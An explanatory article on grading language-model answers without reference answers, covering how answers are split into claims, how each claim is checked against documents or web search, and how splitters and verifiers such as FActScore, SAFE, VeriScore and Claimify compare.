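# Grading language-model answers by the information they contain, without reference answers

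## What it means to grade an answer by its information

The usual way to grade a language model, a program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text, is to ask it questions that somebody has already answered and compare the answers. An answer that the graders accept as correct in advance is called a reference answer. Many of the questions people ask language models have no reference answer, so the grading is usually done by a judge, a second language model that reads the question and the answer. The judge can be asked for a single verdict on the whole answer, or it can be asked smaller questions about the information in it, such as whether a date is right, whether a sentence follows from a document, or whether another answer to the same question contains the same facts. Grading an answer by its information means basing the grade on these smaller questions.

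Suppose someone asks why Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, and a model replies with a short paragraph that makes seven claims:

1. Marie Curie was a scientist.
2. Marie Curie won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics.
3. Marie Curie shared the 1903 prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel.
4. Marie Curie won the 1903 prize for work on radioactivity.
5. Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
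6. Marie Curie won the 1911 prize for discovering radium.
7. Marie Curie won the 1911 prize for discovering uranium.

The last claim is false. Martin Klaproth identified uranium in 1789, and Curie's second prize honoured her discovery of radium and polonium. The answer doesn't mention polonium, so it has one error and one gap.

In holistic grading, the judge gives the whole answer one verdict or score, such as seven out of ten. That score doesn't show whether the judge missed the uranium or noticed it and took off three points. Claim-level grading splits the answer into claims, judges each one, and combines the verdicts into a score. A claim here is a short statement that can be true or false and that a reader can understand on its own, which is why the list above repeats Curie's name. Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, which here is six out of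 seven, or about 86%. Coverage is the share of what a good answer should contain that appears in the answer. If a good answer needs the physics prize, radioactivity, the chemistry prize, radium and polonium, this one has four of the five, or 80%. An answer consisting only of claim 1 would have perfect precision but no coverage. Someone has to draw up the list of what a good answer needs, and a different list gives a different coverage score.

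Judging protocols also differ in how many answers the judge sees at once. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, distinguish pointwise grading, where the judge scores one answer, from pairwise grading, where it picks the better of two, and listwise grading, where it ranks several. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, pointed out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers (thirty answers make 435 pairs), and that pointwise scores are likely to drift when the judge model changes.

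BLEU, an early automatic grader from 2002, scored a machine translation by the word sequences it shared with a human translation, and in 2004 ROUGE did much the same for summaries. But two good summaries can have few words in common. In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau had people mark "content units", small pieces of meaning, in several human summaries of the same text, and weight each unit by the number of summaries that contained it. BERTScore, from 2019, compared numerical representations of words instead of the words themselves. Unlike these methods, language-model judges can grade an answer without a reference text. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. FActScore, published the same year, combined small units of meaning with automatic checking of each fact.

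### Why answer keys are missing or wrong

Some questions have no single right answer. One of the 80 tasks in MT-bench, a question set built by Zheng and colleagues, is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, and no list of acceptable posts could be complete. Even when experts can supply a reference, it helps less than one might expect. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,618 questions that call for a paragraph or more, each with an expert-checked reference, and asked people to choose the better of two answers or declare a tie. People found this hard. Each comparison took about seven minutes, and three further annotators with doctorates matched the resulting labels about 80% of the time. The best automatic grader in the main comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini, matched them 61% of the time using the same reference, though stronger models have appeared since.

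New research is a different case, because an answer key exists only if someone does the research first. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics from specialists, most of which a world expert could finish in about a day or less. It turned answers into numbers wherever possible, so that no judge model had to decide whether two formulas were equivalent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, got 49 of the 50 right after the key was corrected. The graders had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. The errors came to light because the model was good enough to get the right answer where the specialists had slipped.

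Older tests have the same problem on a larger scale. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and examinations, they traced 148 of 152 such cases to a faulty question, answer key or grading program, and only four to the model. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent expression √6P/18. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since the second covers only the 116 of 202 questions that the reviewers kept, but the removal of 86 questions also suggests problems with the original test.

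Answer keys outside physics contain errors too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports that the program used to generate the key for a set of tax questions omitted a rule that stops one line of the calculation from falling below zero. Restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Such errors persist and spread because labels stay fixed after release and the makers of later benchmarks copy them, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes.

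How much harm a bad answer key does depends on how the score is used. *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the keys of 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer, told to defend the keys, upheld 125 of its objections. Dropping those questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two or three points but barely changed their ranking. Of the 60 objections upheld on questions where the leading models disagreed, 39 concerned ambiguity and four concerned a plainly wrong key.

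Judges are still much more accurate when they have a reliable reference answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve judges with and without reference answers on 2,000 responses to reasoning questions, half of them correct. Without the reference, eleven of the twelve lost between 5.6 and 19 percentage points of accuracy. Qwen3-32B, the most accurate, dropped from 95.8% to 78.9%. The twelfth, a very small model, scored below the 50% expected from guessing in both conditions. These questions had short, definite answers, which is where a reference helps most. The case for grading without one therefore rests on questions that have no trustworthy reference answer, where the grader has to check the response against something else.

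### Evidence without a reference answer

An evidence source is whatever a grader checks a claim against. A reference answer is one of several such sources, so a grader without a reference answer can still check claims against the others.

The most direct substitute for a reference answer is a document, either the one the answering model worked from or one found by searching. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant with three retrieved passages replied that they did not answer the question. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply and quoted a price per square foot from the first one. The paper also tested three judges on a larger set of labelled claims, using balanced accuracy,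 which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Random guessing scores 0.5. Access to the source raised the judges' scores from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. The weakest judge with the source beat the strongest without it, although their prices differed by a factor of ten or more.

In the same experiments, sources and references had different effects. On news summaries, placing a correct reference summary beside the original article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added. An article has many acceptable summaries, and a judge given one of them may well treat every departure from it as a fault. The reference did help on questions with a single answer.

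A judge can also use its own knowledge, meaning whatever the model retains from training. This requires no extra material and would probably catch the uranium error, since Curie's discoveries are widely documented, but it is no use for checking an unpublished calculation. It can also interfere when the judge is supposed to grade by a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge should follow the reference it receives, because accepted answers change over time and between regions. The study swapped in false references and told judges to grade by those. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% because it kept grading by what it had learned. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so the problem is worse in some judges than in others. A judge may also fail to use knowledge it has. Zheng and colleagues describe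 GPT-4 accepting a wrong solution to an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately.

A grader can check claims without outside material by asking the answering model the same question many times and seeing which claims recur. If radium turns up in all ten replies and uranium in two, uranium looks like a guess. This check won't catch a mistake the model has thoroughly learned, because that mistake will recur in all ten replies too.

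A grader can also draw criteria from the question itself. "Why did Curie win two Nobel Prizes?" calls for two prizes and a reason for each, and a grader can write those criteria without knowing the reasons. They can show that an answer skipped the second prize, but not that it left out polonium, unless whoever writes them already knows about polonium.

Finally, peer answers are other answers to the same task, which the grader uses for comparison without assuming that any of them is correct. If nine replies mention polonium and a tenth doesn't, that suggests the tenth left something out. But agreement can mislead, because nine replies copied from the same bad web page would repeat the same errors.

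### Surprisal and mutual information

"Information" has an everyday sense and two technical ones, and grading methods use all three. The technical senses are easiest to explain with a die.

Surprisal is the information in a single statement, measured as minus the logarithm of the statement's probability, in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. If someone rolls a fair die out of sight and calls out "it is a six", the statement had probability 1/6, so its surprisal is −log₂(1/6), about 2.58 bits. "It is an even number" had probability 1/2 and carries one bit, the same as the result of a coin toss. "It is a number from one to six" was certain and carries none. In the Curie answer, claim 1 is close to that last case, because anyone who has read the question already expects a Nobel laureate in physics and chemistry to be a scientist. Claim 7 has high surprisal for a well-informed reader, but it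 is false, and surprisal does not measure whether a statement is true. The surprisal of an English sentence also depends on whose probabilities one uses, in practice on the language model and the preceding text, so there is no single correct figure.

Mutual information concerns two things and asks how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, averaged over cases. In symbols,

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂[ p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y)) ],

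where the sum runs over every pair of outcomes, p(x,y) is the probability of the pair, and p(x)·p(y) is what that probability would be if the two had nothing to do with each other. Let two people watch the same die and each report "even" or "odd". The pairs even–even and odd–odd each have probability 1/2; if the reports were unrelated, each pair would have probability 1/4. The ratio is 2, its logarithm is 1, and the average over the two cases is one bit. Let the two people watch different dice and the mutual information is zero.

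If one of the two observers calls every even roll "odd" and every odd roll "even", all of that observer's reports are false. The mutual information is still one bit, because either report still determines the other. If both observers reverse the labels, their reports always agree and are always false, and the mutual information is still one bit.

### Two families of method

Claim-level methods score the parts of an answer separately. They need only one answer and a source of evidence, and they can identify which claim failed. Some score the steps of an argument instead of separate facts, and some weight claims by surprisal, so a predictable claim such as "Curie was a scientist" adds almost nothing to the score.

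The other family measures how much information an answer shares with other answers to the same task. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) belongs here. Robertson and Koyejo show a language model two whole answers, ask whether both respond to the same source, and use many such decisions to estimate TVD-MI, a form of mutual information. The title has misled people, because the method does not break answers into steps or claims, and nothing in its result singles out the uranium claim. Nobody has to decide which claims are true, but the method has the same drawback seen with the backwards observers. Robertson and Koyejo themselves say that their mechanism measures "information shared with peers, not correctness".

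An answer can therefore be informative, correct or useful without being the other two. The statement that Curie was a scientist is correct but gives the asker no new information. The claim that she won a prize for uranium would be new even to a chemist, but it is wrong. The fact that the Nobel ceremony takes place on 10 December is correct and new to many people, but it doesn't explain why she won. Usefulness also depends on who is asking. The flawed answer could be good enough for a pupil who only wanted to know whether the two prizes were for the same work, but not for a curator writing a museum label.

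## Splitting an answer into claims

Claim-level grading needs a list of claims, and a model's reply seldom arrives as one. The seven claims about Marie Curie might have come from a paragraph like this:

> Marie Curie was a truly inspiring scientist. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel for work on radioactivity. In 1911 she won the chemistry prize for discovering radium and uranium. Anyone interested in science should read about her life.

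A splitter, usually a language model with written instructions and a few worked examples, turns the paragraph into the list of claims. Its mistakes affect the grade because the later stages work only from that list. If the splitter drops "and uranium", the later stages won't check it, and if it adds a claim, that claim is graded as if it were part of the answer.

### The steps, applied to the Curie answer

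The first step is to divide the text into its sentences, here four. This is easy in a paragraph but harder in a bulleted answer, because list items often lack a full stop and a simple program may treat several as one sentence.

The splitter then drops whatever nobody could check. The last sentence is advice, so the splitter drops all of it. The first mixes an opinion ("truly inspiring") with a fact, so the splitter keeps only "Marie Curie was a scientist." Hedged statements are harder to handle. "Her notebooks could inspire future chemists" is speculation and can be dropped, but "radiation probably caused her death" makes a claim about how strong the evidence is. Deleting "probably" makes the answer sound more certain than it was.

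The splitter also has to handle pronouns and ambiguity. "She" is Marie Curie both times, and the question makes clear that "the chemistry prize" is a Nobel Prize. But an answer might say that Henri Becquerel and Marie Curie discovered radioactivity and radium, which is roughly right if it means that each made one discovery, in that order, and wrong if it means that both made both. The splitter then has to pick a reading or give up on the sentence.

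It can now break the sentences into claims. The second sentence contains three: Curie won the physics prize, she shared it with two others, and the prize was for work on radioactivity. The third sentence also contains three, covering the chemistry prize, radium and uranium. The claim left over from the first sentence brings the total to seven.

Finally, each claim has to stand alone, so "for discovering uranium" becomes "Marie Curie won the 1911 prize for discovering uranium". Deciding how much context to add takes judgement. "The 1903 Nobel Prize was for work on radioactivity" could lead a search to the 1903 chemistry prize, which Svante Arrhenius won for work on electrolytes, and the claim would look false. Adding Curie's name would probably prevent this, even if the claim doesn't mention physics.

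### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

*FActScore* (2023) grades answers by their "atomic facts", short statements that each contain a single piece of information. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains, the method assumes that nobody could dispute whether a source supports a given fact, and that all facts matter equally. Those assumptions suit biographies, which FActScore was designed to grade, but suit other answers less well. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, criticised FActScore for splitting everything into claims, including opinions, and for not replacing pronouns with names. For example, the FActScore claim "His notable film credits include The Game" is useless without the actor's name.

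SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, kept FActScore's splitting instructions and added two steps, one to replace vague references and one to remove irrelevant claims. It still split too much, producing claims such as "3.2 is a number". From one text it produced four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. An answer can therefore get credit several times for nearly the same statement.

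VeriScore, the alternative that Song and colleagues built, extracts only checkable claims. Each describes one event or state, along with the times, places and other details needed to identify it. The model works on one sentence at a time but also reads up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns as it splits. In text written by GPT-4, VeriScore found 2.31 claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 in short stories, roughly as one would hope, since fiction contains few checkable claims. Three raters compared its lists with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. However, the raters were told to favour lists with the most checkable and least uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce.

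### Claimify

None of these methods handles the Becquerel sentence well. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a splitter from Microsoft Research that extracts nothing from a sentence whose meaning is unclear. Claimify takes a question and its answer, divides the answer into sentences, and processes each sentence in three stages. Each stage prompts a language model with the sentence and some of the sentences around it.

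In the selection stage, the model determines whether the sentence contains anything checkable. It can reject the sentence, keep it, or rewrite it without the uncheckable part. In a sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it removed "mind blowing" and kept the number.

The disambiguation stage looks for unclear references, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows more than one reading, as in the Becquerel sentence. The model judges whether a group of readers, given the question and the context, would probably agree on one meaning. If they would, it rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit. If not, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any part that was clear. For example, it discarded a line about "the announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi", who may have made the announcement or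 designed the project. Depending on the model, Claimify discarded 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences as ambiguous. A false statement can therefore go ungraded if its wording is ambiguous enough.

In the decomposition stage, the model splits what remains into claims that stand alone and puts brackets around anything it inferred from the context. The Curie answer might yield "Marie Curie won the 1911 [Nobel Prize in Chemistry]". The brackets show a reviewer which words are more likely to be wrong because they were inferred.

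Metropolitansky and Larson also propose three tests that apply to any splitter. The first is entailment, which means that if the source text is true, the claim must be true. The uranium claim passes because it is in the answer. "Marie Curie was the only winner of the 1911 chemistry prize" is true but fails because it doesn't follow from the answer.

The second test, which they call coverage, measures how well the claims cover the original text, not how well the answer covers the subject. It breaks each sentence into small elements, labels each one checkable or uncheckable, and looks for it among the claims. If a sentence describes the "iconic" American flag with its 50 stars and 13 stripes, a splitter loses marks for missing the stars or the stripes, and also for including "iconic". *DecMetrics* (2025) uses a simpler version that merges all the claims and estimates the probability that together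 they support the original. Neither version would detect that the Curie answer omits polonium. Zhang (2026) points out in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* that splitting an answer doesn't produce a list of what the answer leaves out.

The third test, decontextualisation, checks whether a claim has kept the context it needs. If John Smith was talking about electric vehicles, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" could look false, because a search might turn up his opposition to regulating AI. In the test, a model writes the fullest possible version of each claim, then the evidence is searched for both versions and the verdicts are compared. Missing context counts against a claim mainly when it changes the verdict. A claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount is acceptable, because a search will find the right court anyway.

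Even when the short and long versions of a claim both have support, the claim fails the test if the evidence for the short version doesn't support the long one. For example, an article about a man who designs buildings could support "Miller has been described as an architect", a claim cut from a sentence about immigration policy.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared four splitters on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. The fourth, DnD, splits sentences and adds context in a single request. GPT-4o did the splitting for all four, and the last column shows results with Google as the search engine.

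| Splitter | Claims entailed by the text | Checkable elements captured | Uncheckable elements kept out | Claims passing the context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

VeriScore keeps opinions out but misses almost half of what it should extract. SAFE and DnD extract most of the facts but also most of the opinions. Claimify does well at both capturing facts and excluding opinions, which is its main advantage. Its lead on context is only about two points, and with Bing as the search engine, its lead over VeriScore could be due to chance.

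Most of the gain comes from the selection stage. Without it, Claimify's combined score for capturing facts and excluding opinions dropped from 83.7 to 54.4. Without disambiguation, it dropped to 75.9. Neither change significantly affected the context test results.

Claimify's designers produced these results themselves, using one set of answers and GPT-4o for both the splitting and the grading. They checked samples by hand and disagreed with five of 80 entailment verdicts. They also acknowledge a gap in the method. Claimify may well accept "The unemployment rate decreased in California" because it contains no ambiguous phrase, but nobody can check that claim without knowing the period.

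Splitters seem to do well on plainer text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of its authors read 410 claims from 15 answers, mostly about science and geography. Only one claim misstated the answer, and 13 needed surrounding text to make sense.

### Claims that are too large or too small

A splitter can be faithful to the text and still produce claims of the wrong size, which changes the score of the same answer. Suppose a grader checks the Curie answer sentence by sentence. Three sentences contain something checkable, and the one about 1911 is false because of what it says about uranium, so factual precision is two out of three, or 67%. If the answer is split into seven claims instead, precision is six out of seven, or 86%. If the splitter also adds "Marie Curie was a person", "Marie Curie won a prize" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel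 Prize", precision rises to nine out of ten, or 90%.

Large claims hide errors, because a verdict of "false" on the 1911 sentence leaves unclear whether the year, the prize, radium or uranium is wrong. Splitting further helps, but there is no natural place to stop. Metropolitansky and Larson show that a claim about plastic bag bans in California and New York could be split until one reaches "California exists", so they left the size of claims out of their tests.

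Splitting an answer into smaller claims also adds work, because each claim needs checking. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran several methods on the same answers, which averaged 465 words. SAFE produced 94 claims per answer, VeriScore produced 34, and FaStFact, a 2025 system built for speed, produced 17. Another way to save time is to extract and check all of an answer's claims in one pass, which *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to do.

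A more serious problem is that small claims can lose meaning. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted and found 12.7% of them incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition. For example, one answer said the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE left out the condition about demand. Another 38% of the incomplete claims contained something ambiguous, and 6% had lost one side of a comparison, as would happen if "radium is more radioactive than uranium" were shortened to "radium is more radioactive".

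VeriFact repairs the claims that SAFE produces. Three language models look for incomplete claims and missing links of time or cause, and a model then rewrites the claims or adds new ones. On a set of answers chosen because they were hard to split, GPT-4o judged 56.7% of SAFE's claims incomplete, compared with 22.5% of VeriFact's. When annotators completed the claims by hand, the verdict changed for 24.9% of them. Fewer claims were judged supported and more were judged contradicted, so the incomplete claims had made the answers look more accurate than they were.

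Causal links are especially easy to lose. Take the sentence "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry because Pierre Curie had died in 1906." Both events happened, but the second did not cause the first. If a splitter returns only the two events as claims, the sentence gets a perfect score. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) describes a benchmark of such texts, made by having a model rewrite summaries of books and television episodes so that each claim stays correct but the story as a whole becomes false.

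Names can cause the same trouble. "Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903, 1911 and 1935" sounds like one person with three prizes, but Marie Curie won the first two and her daughter, Irène Joliot-Curie, won the third. A grader that checks the dates one at a time could find support for all of them. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives a real case, a paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that scored 100% on FActScore because Wikipedia supported each fact separately.

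Two systems from 2026 are designed to avoid using a single size for all claims. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps a core claim together with its qualifiers but scores them separately. In the statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments, the population is the core, and the year and the exclusion are qualifiers. If only the year is wrong, the statement gets two-thirds of the credit. The checker receives the whole statement, so it can look up the right population.

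On 157 biographies, this scoring differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.2 when the same claims counted as wholly right or wholly wrong. The gain is modest, and the comparison favours this scoring because the human scores were themselves shares of atomic facts.

ElementCheck, by contrast, leaves most sentences whole. It draws a graph of each sentence, with people, places and other entities as points and the stated connections as lines. If any two points are more than three steps apart, or if the graph has separate pieces, the system checks the connections individually. Otherwise it checks the whole sentence at once. The second Curie sentence would probably stay whole, since everything in it connects closely to the prize.

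Wang and colleagues compared the balanced accuracy of ElementCheck and VeriScore on 2,468 sentences that both had covered. The two were about equal at separating supported sentences from the rest, at 73.8% and 74.4%. ElementCheck did better when the task also required distinguishing refuted sentences from those with too little evidence, at 57.1% against 51.8%. This suggests that good accuracy doesn't require splitting every sentence. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger similarly found that, for short statements supplied with evidence, checking each statement whole was slightly more accurate than splitting it with TriQua and clearly more accurate than using two other splitters.

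### How much the score depends on the splitter

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) used FActScore to score biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models, changing only the method of splitting them into claims. Across seven methods, the average score ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, and the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5.

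Most of that range in scores comes from one bad splitter, which relied on a grammatical parser and produced claims such as "Rights are civil" and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The other six scored between 33.0% and 35.3%. The splitters with the fewest and the most claims both averaged 33.0%, so smaller claims don't necessarily raise or lower the score. The worked examples in the instructions seemed to matter more than the wording, since two splitters with the same examples but different wording produced nearly the same claims.

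The bad splitter, the parser, also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-4 ranked first with the other six splitters but third with the parser, behind ChatGPT and the much weaker Alpaca 65B. GPT-4's biographies contained the most claims in the study, and about one in six of the claims that the parser drew from them had no support in the original sentence. Using the same splitter for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a splitter can handle one model's writing worse than another's.

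Wanner and colleagues recommend first discarding any claim that its source sentence doesn't support, then checking the rest. With FActScore's own splitter, this raised ChatGPT's score from 52.2% to 59.9%. Some of that rise may come from refusals, because the data included replies in which a model said it knew nothing about the person, and a splitter can turn those into claims the model didn't make.

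Their advice on choosing a splitter is more debatable. They prefer the one that produces the most claims supported by the source sentence. Their own splitter did best by that measure. It drew on Bertrand Russell's idea that complex statements are built from simple ones about single things or pairs of things. But a splitter can raise its score by dividing sentences more finely, whether or not the extra claims are useful. For example, SAFE's four claims about Longwood House would score better than the one sentence they came from.

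## Checking each claim without an answer key

Once a splitter has turned an answer into claims, the grader has to determine which are true. To check the false claim that Marie Curie won the 1911 prize for discovering uranium without a reference answer, the grader can search a fixed set of documents, search the web, have the judge model assess the claim without sources, or ask the answering model the same question again. Any of these methods can catch or miss the error.

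### A fixed set of documents

FActScore checks claims against English Wikipedia. People first did this by hand. Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, and paid freelancers corrected an automatically generated list of the claims and looked each one up. They marked each claim as supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the person. Where two freelancers labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims from InstructGPT, 58.3% of those from ChatGPT and 71.5% of those from Perplexity, which could search the web.

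This cost about $4 per biography, so *FActScore* also introduces an automatic version. A search program finds Wikipedia passages related to the claim, and a judge model receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?" For the uranium claim, the best passage would describe the 1911 prize and name radium and polonium, and the judge should answer "False". But Curie also studied the rays that uranium gives off, and a weak judge might mistake a passage about that work for support because it contains her name and the word "uranium".

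When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's claims without the passages, it accepted 82.1%, almost twice the human figure. With them, it accepted 47.6%, and most of its remaining mistakes were unsupported claims it accepted. The designers then added a second check, which hides each word of the claim in turn and uses the documents to estimate how likely the hidden word is. A claim had to pass both checks. With ChatGPT as the judge, this rejected too many claims, and all three systems scored below the human figures.

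Two verifiers can also disagree about the same documents. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) compared two on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a service that answers questions by drawing on Reddit comments. MiniCheck, a small model built for checking claims against documents, marked 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, while a general language model marked 11.0%. Only 8.7% of the claims were marked unsupported by both. Both ranked finance highest for unsupported claims, so the ranking of topics may be more trustworthy than either percentage.

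### Live search

Wikipedia leaves out a lot, so SAFE replaced it with Google. For each claim, a language model writes up to five search queries, reading short extracts from the results after each one, and then decides whether the results support the claim. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts up to 13 calls for one claim: two to make the claim self-contained and check its relevance, five to write queries, five to search, and one for the verdict. The uranium claim would probably need only one search, because many pages about the 1911 prize name the two elements.

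Jerry Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's verdicts with the FActScore freelancers' labels on about 16,000 claims. The two agreed 72% of the time. They then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. They also estimated that SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as the freelancers. However, they were judging a system they had developed, and they could use the whole web, while the freelancers had worked from Wikipedia alone. If a claim was true but missing from Wikipedia, a freelancer who had followed the instructions would look wrong. The comparison shows that SAFE was a cheap replacement for that kind of labelling, but not how it compares with a professional fact-checker.

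SAFE does much worse on harder material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on 621 claims from AI-written research reports. SAFE, using GPT-4.1, judged 55.9% of them correctly. Roughly 60% of the claims were supported, so a verifier that accepted every claim would have done slightly better. SAFE recognised only 40.6% of the supported claims. Research claims seldom appear word for word in a search extract, and this kind of verifier tends to label a claim "unsupported" when a search finds nothing.

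Huang and colleagues built a verifier, DeepFact-Eval, that reads much more. It takes context from the whole report, summarises the documents it finds, and then asks detailed questions about each one. If it still lacks enough evidence, it searches again. With GPT-4.1, it was right 83.4% of the time and cost $1.16 per claim. With GPT-5, it was right 87.2% of the time. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost with GPT-4.1 to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. Wang and colleagues note that short extracts often leave out what matters, so FaStFact also retrieves longer stretches of text.

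People also found these reports hard to check. Huang and colleagues recruited specialists with doctoral-level training and hid claims with known answers among the ones they checked. Working alone in their own fields, the specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. After three rounds of reviewing AI verifiers' verdicts and evidence, they got 90.9% right. This process also produced the labels for the test. Two of the three AI verifiers were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so the labels may be biased towards its judgments and inflate its score.

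On more ordinary long answers, verifiers tend to make the opposite mistake and accept too many claims. Zheng and colleagues compared EAVer with other verifiers on FaStFact-Bench, a collection of 6,954 claims with human labels, and measured how many of the unsupported claims each verifier accepted. One of the other verifiers, FIRE, keeps searching until it can decide about a claim.

| Verifier | Web searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted |
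|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0 | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0 | 42.1% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48.1% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 35.9% |

SAFE ran on GPT-4.1 here and made more than a hundred searches per answer, but it was no better at rejecting unsupported claims than GPT-4.1 alone. EAVer is a small model that Zheng and colleagues trained to group related claims, search only when its confidence is low, and reuse what it finds. It still accepted more than a third of the claims it should have rejected. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because each system extracted its own claims and only those that matched the human list counted. Models stronger than Opus 4.8 have since appeared.

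Search can mislead a verifier because a page can resemble a claim without supporting it. *CoVer* (2026) describes a system that rechecks any claim it is about to accept and discards evidence that merely quotes a rumour, sets up a fact-check, or concerns a different person or time. A page headed "Did Marie Curie discover uranium?" would closely match the claim that she did, even if the answer on the page were no. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. Einstein won the 1921 prize but received it in 1922, so a search finds pages with both years.

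### Unsupported is not the same as false

A verifier may reject a claim because the evidence contradicts it or because there is no evidence either way. FActScore labels both cases "not supported". Its designers examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. In seven others, the problem was clear only from the whole page, often because the page left out something it should have included if the claim were true. One of those seven claims was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities. His page doesn't mention any donations, but he may well have made some.

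Three of the 30 were labelling mistakes. Zamfir Arbore, for example, did work for the newspaper *Românul*, but the information was on the newspaper's page, not his.

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and a smaller model checked claims from the articles against Wikipedia. Where Wikipedia had a page on the subject, it supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and didn't settle the other 30.5%. A grader with only two verdicts would count the unsettled claims as failures along with the contradicted ones, so nearly a third of the claims would fail.

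The figure for contradicted claims may be too high. A human reviewer checked 99 of the judge's verdicts, 33 of each kind, and found only 24 contradicted claims in the whole sample, so at least nine of the judge's 33 "contradicted" verdicts were wrong. The judge was more reliable on the other two kinds of verdict.

Grading claims that a source doesn't include the same way as claims it contradicts penalizes answers about obscure subjects the most. Suppose a model writes two biographies with ten claims each, one of Marie Curie and one of a village doctor, and all twenty claims are true. Wikipedia includes all ten facts about Curie but only four of those about the doctor. If the only verdicts are "supported" and "not supported", the first biography scores 100% and the second 40%.

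Something like this may affect real scores. In the human ratings for *FActScore*, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it described became more obscure. Language models are less reliable on obscure people, so much of that drop is probably real error. But Wikipedia also tends to have less information about them, and a single "not supported" label doesn't distinguish false claims from true ones that Wikipedia omits.

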